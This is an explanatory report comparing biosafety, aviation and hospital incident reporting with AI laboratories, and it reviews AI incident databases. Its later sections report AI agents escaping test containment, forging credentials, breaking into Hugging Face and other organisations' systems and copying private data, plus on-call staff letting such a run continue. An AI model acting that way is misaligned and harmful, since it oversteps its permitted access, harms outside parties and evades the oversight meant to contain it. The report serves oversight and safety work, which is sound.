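Texas A&M University kept quiet about a laboratory infection for more than a year. In February 2006 a worker caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber that researchers used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. The university had to notify CDC immediately but did so only in April 2007, after a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had requested its records. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents that summer, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The *Brucella* species have since been removed from the select agent list, so failing to report the same infection would no longer break this rule.

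The regulators have been criticised too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the select agent programme for a year and in 2017 reported safety lapses and a lack of independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*. CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories of the kind they regulate.

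### How many accidents does nobody hear about?

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed count of published laboratory accidents. The researchers searched the medical literature and three online sources in English, Chinese and German. Two people searched separately and compared results, and a third checked the data. Of 164 reports, 94 had enough detail to include, and these described 309 infections with 51 pathogens. Eight people died. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 per cent of the infections.

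Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past its containment. Most harmed few people or none, but one at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people. They trace that escape to expired disinfectant. The 16 include the two CDC accidents of 2014. Their table lists the H5N1 accident under the poultry laboratory that received the virus, not the CDC laboratory that contaminated it, so even a careful catalogue can omit the detail an investigator would most want.

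These totals depend heavily on who chose to report infections. American laboratories account for 238 of the 309 infections and Chinese laboratories for 11, a gap that surely reflects publishing more than safety. Of the American infections, 109 came from a single outbreak of *Salmonella* among students and laboratory staff.

Canada is a rare case where published reports of laboratory infections can be compared with mandatory ones. Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of three infections there over almost 22 years. The national reporting system, which covers only licensed facilities, confirmed seven between 2016 and 2020. These figures suggest that the published literature misses well over half of infections, even in a country with good records, but the numbers are too small for a precise estimate.

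A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), which extends the period to 2024, counts 712 infections in 250 reports. Three more years of accidents are unlikely to have more than doubled the total, so much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers searched and what they included.

Laboratory accidents go unpublished for several reasons. Severe cases are more likely to be written up than mild ones. A technician who catches tuberculosis may have been infected outside the laboratory, so the case may not be recognized as an accident. And *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* points out that the case studies behind reviews of these accidents rely on laboratories reporting themselves.

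Official safety claims need similar care. The select agent programme states that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in American laboratories since 2000, and plague is a select agent. But the programme can exempt weakened strains, and a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 had been working with an exempt strain. The programme's claim can therefore be accurate while leaving out a death that happened because people thought the material was safe.

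Mandatory reporting therefore works fairly well for finding out about accidents. It brings in hundreds of cases that nobody would have published, and in Canada the reports arrive within days. There is much less evidence that it prevents accidents.

### Do penalties keep people quiet?

Laboratory staff have good reason to fear reporting even a trivial accident to an authority that can close their laboratory. All eight losses that American laboratories reported in 2023 turned out to be record-keeping errors, yet in 2024 the programme referred every reported loss to the FBI. A researcher who has miscounted some vials may well recount them and not report the discrepancy.

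The law can punish institutions for failing to report an accident without punishing them for the accident itself. In Canada, failing to report is an offence. The Public Health Agency of Canada can respond with a notice of non-compliance, more frequent inspections or new licence conditions, depending on how serious the failure was. In 2024, the American programme received 282 reports of losses and releases, suspended or revoked no registrations, and referred one institution for investigation and possible fines. These figures suggest that an institution that reports an accident is unlikely to be penalised.

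Laboratory staff may not look at the figures, however, and they will have heard of the Texas A&M case. They could conclude from it that hiding an infection is expensive, or that the mistake was to leave a record of it. The first conclusion is more convincing if people expect to be caught. Texas A&M was caught because state universities must release many of their records to anyone who asks, a requirement that doesn't apply to private AI companies.

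Nobody knows how many reports the penalties suppress. Tran and colleagues accept that laboratories may be under-reporting but cannot estimate by how much. The recent increases in reports in both countries suggest that penalties have not deterred everyone, but a system without penalties might have received more. Since November 2021, Canada has also accepted voluntary reports of incidents that the law does not cover, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada, and other industries go further by protecting the people who make such reports. A sensible compromise would penalise institutions for concealing incidents and protect the technicians who report them. This would have made it easier for staff at Texas A&M to report the infection there and riskier for their managers to hide it.

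### What AI research could copy

Biosafety's most useful idea for AI is to decide in advance which events need a report, according to how dangerous the work is. In a level 3 laboratory, a possible exposure is enough to require a report, so the person on call doesn't have to judge whether it matters. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether agents scanning a network during a hacking test mattered, and they judged wrongly.

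An AI institution could give each test a level based on what the model can do, which safeguards are off and what the model could reach. OpenAI's hacking tests without classifiers would be near the top. At that level, the agent's reaching the internet in late May would have required an immediate report, even though nobody yet knew of any harm. The fish agent would be lower because it used an ordinary email account and had permission to edit the database. The university would have to report immediately only once it was clear that the agent had affected somebody else's data, as the 600 overwritten entries would show.

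If companies had to report exposures without waiting for evidence of harm, the login to the stranger's cloud storage would count as one. The company would report it on the day the engineer found it, then investigate whether the model had damaged anything. The same rule would cover runs in which a model found an open connection and left it alone, which Anthropic did not count in July. Many of these reports would probably be ruled out, as 31 exposures were in Canada, but that is tolerable if the first notice is a short phone call.

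The American schedule of an immediate call and a form within seven days looks realistic for AI, since Anthropic and AISI both published within about a week of discovering their incidents. But Anthropic's first report included an explanation that the company later withdrew. Canada avoids this problem by not requiring root causes until the follow-up report.

A local committee would help universities most, since they currently have nobody responsible for handling the fish case. It would have to review risky AI experiments before they start, as biosafety committees do, so that it already knows what an agent is for when an incident begins. The two outside members are also worth copying. Louisville's two business days would be reasonable for choosing who will investigate an agent, but far too long for stopping one.

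### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no agreed list of dangerous systems, and a list of named models would not work nearly as well as a list of microbes. A laboratory can identify anthrax by testing it, and anthrax is much the same wherever it is stored, whereas a model's behaviour can change greatly with its instructions and tools. Lists also change slowly, while an AI company might replace its best model twice in a year. The two agencies proposed the latest revision of the select agent list in January 2024, and it took effect a year later.

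A list of test conditions would last longer, but somebody would still have to decide which conditions apply. American institutions choose their own containment levels in consultation with the lead researcher, using a shared federal handbook and established risk groups for microbes. AI companies have no comparable handbook or risk groups in common use, and a company hurrying to finish a test has a reason to choose a low containment level.

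AI models are also harder to track than pathogens because their files can be copied. A laboratory must get approval before sending a select agent elsewhere, and the programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. The laboratory can also count its vials to see whether any are missing. A thief who copies a model's files leaves the originals in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft. Inventories can fail even for physical items. In 2014, NIH staff who were moving laboratories found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. OpenAI had the same problem with the copy it overlooked in July 2026.

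AI incidents also move faster. An infection usually takes days to develop, which gives doctors time to offer antibiotics, so Canada's median delay of five days is tolerable. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published reached other systems within an hour. But AI incidents can be easier to reconstruct, because a complete log can show every command an agent gave, whereas biologists have no comparable record of what a technician inhaled.

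A rule tied to research grants, like the NIH guidelines, would cover the university with the fish agent but not the companies behind the break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own tests. The guidelines apply to institutions that take NIH money for the kind of research they govern, and the Congressional Research Service notes that federal biosafety policy generally does not cover privately funded work. An executive order of May 2025 acknowledged this gap by asking for a strategy on dangerous privately funded biology.

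The select agent law and Canada's licensing system avoid this by attaching the duty to report to the dangerous activity, regardless of who funds it. Companies may still not report. Private businesses held half of Canada's licences in 2024 but accounted for only six of the 71 confirmed exposures. Their work may be safer. But their exposures affected an average of four people each, about twice the national figure, as one would expect if companies reported large accidents and not small ones. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that more people may have been working nearby, and six cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

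## Do no-blame reporting systems work?

Laboratories report biosafety accidents because laws or funders require them to. The United States has similar requirements for aviation accidents, but since 1976 it has also asked pilots, controllers and mechanics to report their own mistakes voluntarily, in return for some protection from punishment. Hospitals and software companies have adopted similar systems. These systems produce many reports, but there is much less evidence that they prevent accidents. Institutions would also have to redesign the protection for AI researchers, who have more to fear from their employers than from regulators.

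### How the aviation system works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

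The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. Less than four months later, it agreed to let NASA receive and analyse the reports. NASA knows a lot about aircraft but cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular with the current rules, the FAA expected people to report more if somebody else handled the raw reports and kept them anonymous. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976.

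A pilot who misreads an instruction and descends too low, without anyone being hurt, can send NASA a report with her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts, mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, can contact her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her or anyone else involved. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA without giving names.

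The FAA may still learn of the descent from another source, such as radar. It cannot use her report against her, but it can open a case with its own evidence and find that she broke a rule. If she can use the strip to prove that she filed within ten days of the mistake, or of when she should have noticed it, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show she is not competent to fly. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

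"No blame" is a loose description, because the FAA can still record a violation and waives only its own penalties. An airline that hears about the descent can still discipline the pilot. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was the vital provision. The FAA's early decision to hand the reports to NASA suggests that who receives them matters at least as much.

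The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total.

### Error, risky habit or recklessness

A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but not people who are reckless or mean to do harm. The psychologist James Reason popularised the term in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that staff need to trust the organisation enough to report and to know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. To help draw that line, he recommended a substitution test, which means considering whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing one person will achieve little because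 the next person will probably repeat the mistake.

David Marx brought the idea to hospital managers in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). In Marx's best-known scheme, managers console a person who made an error, coach a person who has developed a risky habit, and punish a person who knowingly ignored a serious and unjustified risk. For example, a nurse who misreads a label has made an error, while one who no longer checks labels because the ward is always busy has a risky habit and probably no longer sees the danger.

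In the invented fish case, the whole research group had the risky habit of sharing a login. Coaching the doctoral student would do little good unless somebody also repaired the read-only access. By contrast, an engineer who started a hacking test to meet a deadline, knowing that the test machine was online, would be reckless. OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the run continue on 27 June, are harder to classify. The company had no rule requiring them to pause, so many trained responders might have done the same, and they would probably pass the substitution test.

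All this depends on someone judging another person's state of mind, and people tend to judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it lies. In the fish case, the head of the group might decide whether the student was careless. The student would be unwise to rely on that judgment, because the head had allowed the broken access to continue for weeks.

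Software engineers have their own version, the blameless post-incident review, or postmortem. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw described how it worked at the online marketplace Etsy. Engineers whose actions contributed to a failure gave a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. The reviewers presumed that each action had made sense to the engineer at the time, and tried to find out why. The engineers could then teach colleagues how to avoid the same mistakes.

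Anthropic invoked this tradition in July 2026 when it wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Allspaw's promise protected individual engineers, whereas Anthropic was applying the idea to its contractor, Irregular. This was gracious, and it may have helped the two companies investigate together. But Anthropic's report does not explain which company was supposed to check the internet connection, or whether either had agreed to, and another laboratory hiring a contractor would want to know. A blameless review should still record who did what, because reviewers can't otherwise find out why their actions seemed reasonable.

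### More reports or fewer accidents?

Danish air traffic control offers the most striking evidence that protecting people who report mistakes increases reporting. Before 2001, Danish controllers who reported a mistake risked prosecution, and journalists could obtain their reports. Parliament then made reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or mistakes due to alcohol or drugs. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), by Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the national air traffic company Naviair, records an increase from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

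Nørbjerg's paper compares one company before and after the law, with no control group, but it's hard to think of another explanation for a sixtyfold jump in reports. Which part of the law caused the jump is less clear, because Parliament also made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable. Controllers surely did not start making sixty times as many mistakes, so the old figure must have been nearly useless as a measure of safety. The new figure doesn't show whether flying became safer either. Mid-air collisions are so rare that a country as small as Denmark could not detect an improvement in one year.

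Amy Edmondson encountered the same problem in a six-month study of eight nursing units in two American hospitals, published as *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts and asking staff, and nurses filled in a survey about teamwork and leadership. The detected error rate ranged from roughly 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days, and the units with better leadership and working relationships had the higher rates.

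A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. People in units with high rates talked openly about mistakes, while those in units with low rates were often afraid of getting into trouble. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to reveal errors and did not necessarily make more of them. The sample was only eight units, and nobody could count the errors that staff hid. Still, the finding matters for ranking AI laboratories by the number of incidents they disclose, because such a ranking might put the most honest laboratory last.

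Larger hospital studies suggest that reporting systems miss many incidents. *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (Sari et al., 2007) reviewed the notes of 1,006 admissions to one English hospital and found 110 in which an incident had harmed the patient. The hospital's reporting system had picked up six of these.

Collecting more reports does not seem to make hospitals safer. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly six million reports from English hospitals and found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after reports, but little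 evidence of better results for patients or of changes in management. One likely reason is that hospitals copied aviation's reporting forms but not the work that follows a report. A hospital with two people to read thousands of reports about falls will learn little from receiving more.

Nobody can say how much the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed to improvements in airline safety. American airlines have become far safer since it began in 1976, but regulators also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and pilots got better simulators and navigation.

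The number of reports doesn't show whether these systems work either. It is a poor measure of safety because both a rise and a fall can be good signs. NASA welcomed the surge in reports in 2023 as a good sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records a drop in reports to a separate voluntary programme for the foundation's members, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that better safety, seasonal effects or lower participation could explain the drop.

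AI laboratories have an advantage because they can search their transcripts. A search can show how often a problem occurs, as AISI's review did for Mythos 5, which voluntary reports cannot do. But a search finds only what people think to look for. A technician might report that a contractor's machines keep coming back online after updates, which no transcript would show. A single report like that is valuable even if nobody knows how common the problem is, just as a report from the United crew would have been valuable to TWA.

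### Objections to no-blame reporting

Victims have the best reason to object to no-blame reporting. The museum in the fish case wants its database repaired and may want somebody to answer for the damage, and a frank discussion inside the university gives it neither. Defenders can reply that a learning review does not have to replace an accountability inquiry. ASRS excludes accidents, and independent investigators handle the serious ones. The FAA's waiver does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

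This reply works only if the victims learn what happened. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Other changes in Michigan may account for some of the fall, but the result is still useful evidence against the common fear among lawyers that admitting a mistake will bring many more claims.

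A company may also use the language of blamelessness to protect itself. Congress passed a law in 2005 to encourage candour by letting American hospitals keep certain safety analyses out of court. In 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that hospitals could not use this protection to withhold records they had to keep for other purposes. An AI company might similarly claim that all the evidence about a break-in belongs to a confidential learning review. Confidentiality should cover what people tell the reviewers, but not the transcripts, access logs or release decisions, which existed before anyone promised confidentiality.

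The reports may also mislead. People choose what to report, they may describe their own part too favourably, and some file mainly to get the waiver. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a warning that NASA does not verify the reports. Unverified reports are acceptable in a system meant to point investigators towards hazards, provided that somebody checks them before acting. Checking may be unusually easy for AI incidents, because an investigator can compare the researcher's account with the agent's transcript.

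### What a junior researcher risks

ASRS can offer pilots something valuable because the FAA controls their licences. AI researchers have no such licence. An engineer who reports a colleague's mistake, or their own, could lose a job, unvested shares, or a work visa tied to the job. A doctoral student depends on a supervisor for funding and references, and the supervisor may be the person who caused the problem. An AI equivalent of ASRS could promise secrecy, but only the employer or employment law could protect the researcher from retaliation by the employer.

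Removing names also protects reporters less in a small field. American aviation has so many flights that a report about a low descent could be about any of a large number of pilots, but a report about an agent that overwrote entries in a museum's fish database could be about only one research group, and probably one student. Even among large companies, a few details about an unreleased model could reveal where the reporter works.

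More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024 asking for better protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. A hotline is worth having, but staff must trust the company not to work out who called, and an investigator often cannot ask an anonymous caller follow-up questions. The letter, printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, also called for an anonymous route to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. An outside body could use NASA's method of contacting the reporter first and then destroying the record of their name.

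An AI reporting system would need a different rule about crimes, however. NASA forwards reports of crimes with the names attached, and breaking into a stranger's computer is usually a crime when a person does it on purpose. If an AI reporting system copied this rule, an engineer could lose all protection by reporting that an agent had broken into something, even though such incidents are the most important to report. Whether a person loses protection should therefore depend on what that person knew and intended, regardless of what the agent did.

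Whistleblower law offers some further protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain safety staff who disclose a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, not to a private evaluator such as METR. The login to a stranger's cloud storage in the invented company case would probably be far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, though other employment laws might protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime.

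Contracts can also discourage reporting, and a just-culture policy does little for an employee whose contract appears to forbid it. In 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, senators then asked the company about agreements that may have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators.

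### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that disputed the company's account and said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

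OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust but gave no details of the information involved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter also said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests.

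*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who had also investigated that incident. OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

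Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can raise a legitimate safety concern and break an information rule in doing so. OpenAI also has good reason to protect its secrets. In the same month, authorities arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages make a later investigation harder, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three shared.

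The case resembles one from 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi found this account troubling if true, but warned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

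Three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, and one of them was told it was for how he talked to an investigator whom the company had invited. An event like this would make colleagues hesitate to report problems, whoever is right, but there is no public measurement of whether OpenAI's staff now report less. The company could have reduced the problem by giving staff a written rule before METR arrived, stating what they could show the investigators and through which channel. It could also have let someone outside management decide whether the three had broken the rule. Dekker's question about who draws the line is especially relevant here because OpenAI was judging contacts with people who were investigating OpenAI.

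On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. They asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anybody else for raising concerns.

Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees did what a reporting system is supposed to encourage, but their warning made no difference. A promise of protection would not have been enough in this case, so a laboratory needs a named person who must answer such warnings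 in writing and has the authority to pause the test.

The executives would also have a weaker claim to protection than the staff who warned them, because someone who makes a decision after a clear warning cannot easily call the result an honest mistake. A court or inquiry would still need to hear the executives' own account before reaching that conclusion. Protecting an employee also does not require excusing the employer. A university can promise not to punish the doctoral student for reporting the shared login and still owe the museum an explanation, a repaired database and perhaps compensation.

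## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

An honest report can prevent a repeat in the laboratory that wrote it, but other laboratories need a way to find it. Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents for this purpose. Most of these databases collect what journalists and companies have already published, so they cover famous break-ins well but contain very few laboratory accidents that no outsider noticed.

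### How the main databases work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. It accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and a public leaderboard encourages people to submit more. An editor attaches each report to an existing incident or opens a new one, with a number, a short description, and a list of who built the system, who used it and who suffered harm.

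Entries can also carry labels from several classification schemes, some for types of harm and others for technical causes. Sean McGregor, who developed the database, assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. Researchers at MIT now use language models to classify the incidents. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used the results.

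The OECD compiles its database of AI incidents almost entirely with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an expert group develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. A news service called Event Registry supplies articles from reputable outlets and groups those about the same event. An AI system then classifies each event as an incident, a hazard, background information or irrelevant, and writes a summary. It is unclear how much news the monitor draws on, because the methodology page gives 150,000 articles a day, while a separate OECD introduction gives 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day.

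Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository in 2019 as an independent project. Members of the public can submit cases, and the repository's own contributors classify them. The repository includes potential harm, but its definition of an incident requires an event "that becomes public". This excludes any accident that a laboratory keeps to itself, however serious.

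In October 2024, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, launched AI Incident Sharing, a scheme that lets organisations report incidents through a web form. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the reports with trusted members. Organisations that submit incidents can be considered for membership. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it suits reports of such attacks better than reports of harm caused by a model.

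| Database | What it admits | Who classifies | Approximate size | Can a laboratory report in confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near harm | Human editors; MIT adds machine labels | 1,800 incidents | No established route |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | An AI system | 14,000 entries | No; it works from published news |
| AIAAIC repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm | The repository's contributors | No reliable current total | No established route |
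| MITRE's scheme | Incidents that organisations choose to share | MITRE | Not visible to outsiders | Yes |

Globaia, which keeps its own sample of incidents, reports over 14,000 entries in the OECD monitor and over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database, but these figures are not comparable. The second is probably a count of news reports rather than incidents, because incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page had reached 1,817 by autumn 2026. One incident on that page has 34 reports.

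### The Hugging Face case in two databases

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these methods because readers can check the entries against the long account OpenAI later published. The OECD monitor has at least ten entries that touch on the case, dated from 20 July to 6 September 2026, and the AI Incident Database has one main entry.

The OECD's entries classify the harm differently. The earliest, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), lists it as harm to property. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, dated a day later, lists it as disruption of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, dated 31 July, classifies the case as only a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred yet", although the summary at the top of the entry mentions breaches at Hugging Face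 and at the cloud company Modal.

| | OECD, 21 July | OECD, 31 July | AI Incident Database | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Critical infrastructure disrupted; no customer data stolen | None yet | Hugging Face and OpenAI both harmed | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data and four private code repositories |
| Did agents leave OpenAI's network? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, from 8 July |

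The 31 July entry's claim that no agents left OpenAI's network is wrong about the Hugging Face case. It probably came from a Reuters story of that day, which Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted. Two people had told Reuters that OpenAI was looking into additional escapes, and one of them thought none of the agents in those cases had left the company's network. The OECD's software seems to have applied this remark to the Hugging Face case as well. A human editor might have made the same mistake, but would have been more likely to notice that an agent can't break into another company without leaving its own network.

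The 21 July entry is right about the network, but its statement that nobody stole customer data is too reassuring. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, but its report describes agents downloading a large private file from a user's account with credentials they had forged using material from Hugging Face. The entry may have matched what journalists knew on 21 July, but a reader who finds it months later has no sign that a fuller account exists.

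Other entries contain smaller errors. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) says the models breached "four other platforms". OpenAI had reported that they used four accounts on four services, which is different from breaching the services themselves. Another entry from the same day, the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), correctly notes that Modal's core platform was safe. Fortune reported that Hugging Face had amended its own post to make this clear, yet the 31 July entry again lists Modal among the companies breached.

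The monitor records one incident in many entries, and some of those entries also cover other incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) covers models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in one sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the Hugging Face break-in with agents' takeover of a German programming site.

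The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) is much better. It names its editor, Daniel Atherton, and marks the companies' own statements as responses. Atherton's dated notes continue to 25 September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of the agents' activity. He also explains that the incident date, 11 July, is an inference from Hugging Face's account. An earlier version, created on 22 July (AI Incident Database, 2026), had eight reports, and the later one has twelve.

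Even so, the twelve reports do not include OpenAI's technical report or the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Eight are news articles, three are company statements and one is the outside reconstruction. A patient reader could learn from the linked articles that OpenAI's staff had missed earlier signs, but would not learn from the entry that many of the agents had impossible tasks or that on-call staff had let the run continue on 27 June. Another laboratory would need facts like these to avoid a similar incident. The entry also names only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed, and omits the Modal customer whose application the agents took over.

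### Why the counts mislead

Anthropic has the most entries in the AI Incident Database for July's break-ins, but these counts don't show which company's models behave worse. Anthropic's first three incidents each have their own entry, whereas OpenAI has one entry for an attack that involved about 700 agents. Both ways of counting are reasonable, since Anthropic's models broke into three unrelated organisations.

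Inconsistent dates cause a similar problem. All three Anthropic entries are dated 30 July, when the company disclosed the incidents, although the earliest break-in happened in April. The Hugging Face entry uses the date of the break-in. A monthly chart of these dates would show a surge in July that partly reflects Anthropic's decision to search its old transcripts.

Calculating an incident rate also requires the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Anthropic and AISI both published the number of runs they had searched, which makes their figures far more informative than incident counts alone. The database's short descriptions of Anthropic's incidents omit that number.

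News coverage adds another bias. The Anthropic break-ins at two of the organisations have 16 reports each, while an entry about Google's Gemini reaching three companies' protected systems during a test has one. This might reflect the seriousness of the events, but it might equally reflect how much each company published and how busy reporters were that week. The OECD's own *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) handles the problem sensibly by sorting the monitor's material into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can still fall because journalists have turned to other topics, even if the number of incidents has not changed. The security company Enkrypt AI warns that the counts in its *Agent Incident Registry* reflect who publishes rather than who gets attacked.

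The most serious omission is the causes of incidents, because voluntary databases seldom receive the private records that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have. Entries may also lack later findings. The database's description of the Opus 4.7 incident mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deleted records that Anthropic disclosed in September.

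A post on classification from the AI Incident Database argues that language models could handle a growing number of reports and relabel old entries under new schemes, if the quality is acceptable. Automated relabelling seems fairly safe because an editor has already established what happened. The OECD's errors came from an earlier step, where software had to identify the event each article described.

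### A proposed form and monitoring rules

Sidhu and colleagues respond to these gaps with a reporting template and monitoring guidelines that cover what an organisation should record. Under the guidelines, an organisation would set a target time for detecting incidents and, if it missed the target, escalate the matter, for example to an outside auditor. It would count false alarms and missed incidents, and recalibrate its alarms on a schedule and after each major change to a system. Staff could filter out repeated alerts, but the filter must never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

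The organisation would log a model's inputs, outputs, version and settings, and any changes to its tools and safeguards, in a format that reveals tampering. After an incident, it would record how many people or systems were affected and for how long. It would also collect as little personal data as possible. Sidhu and colleagues accept that this conflicts with keeping complete logs, and leave each organisation to find a balance.

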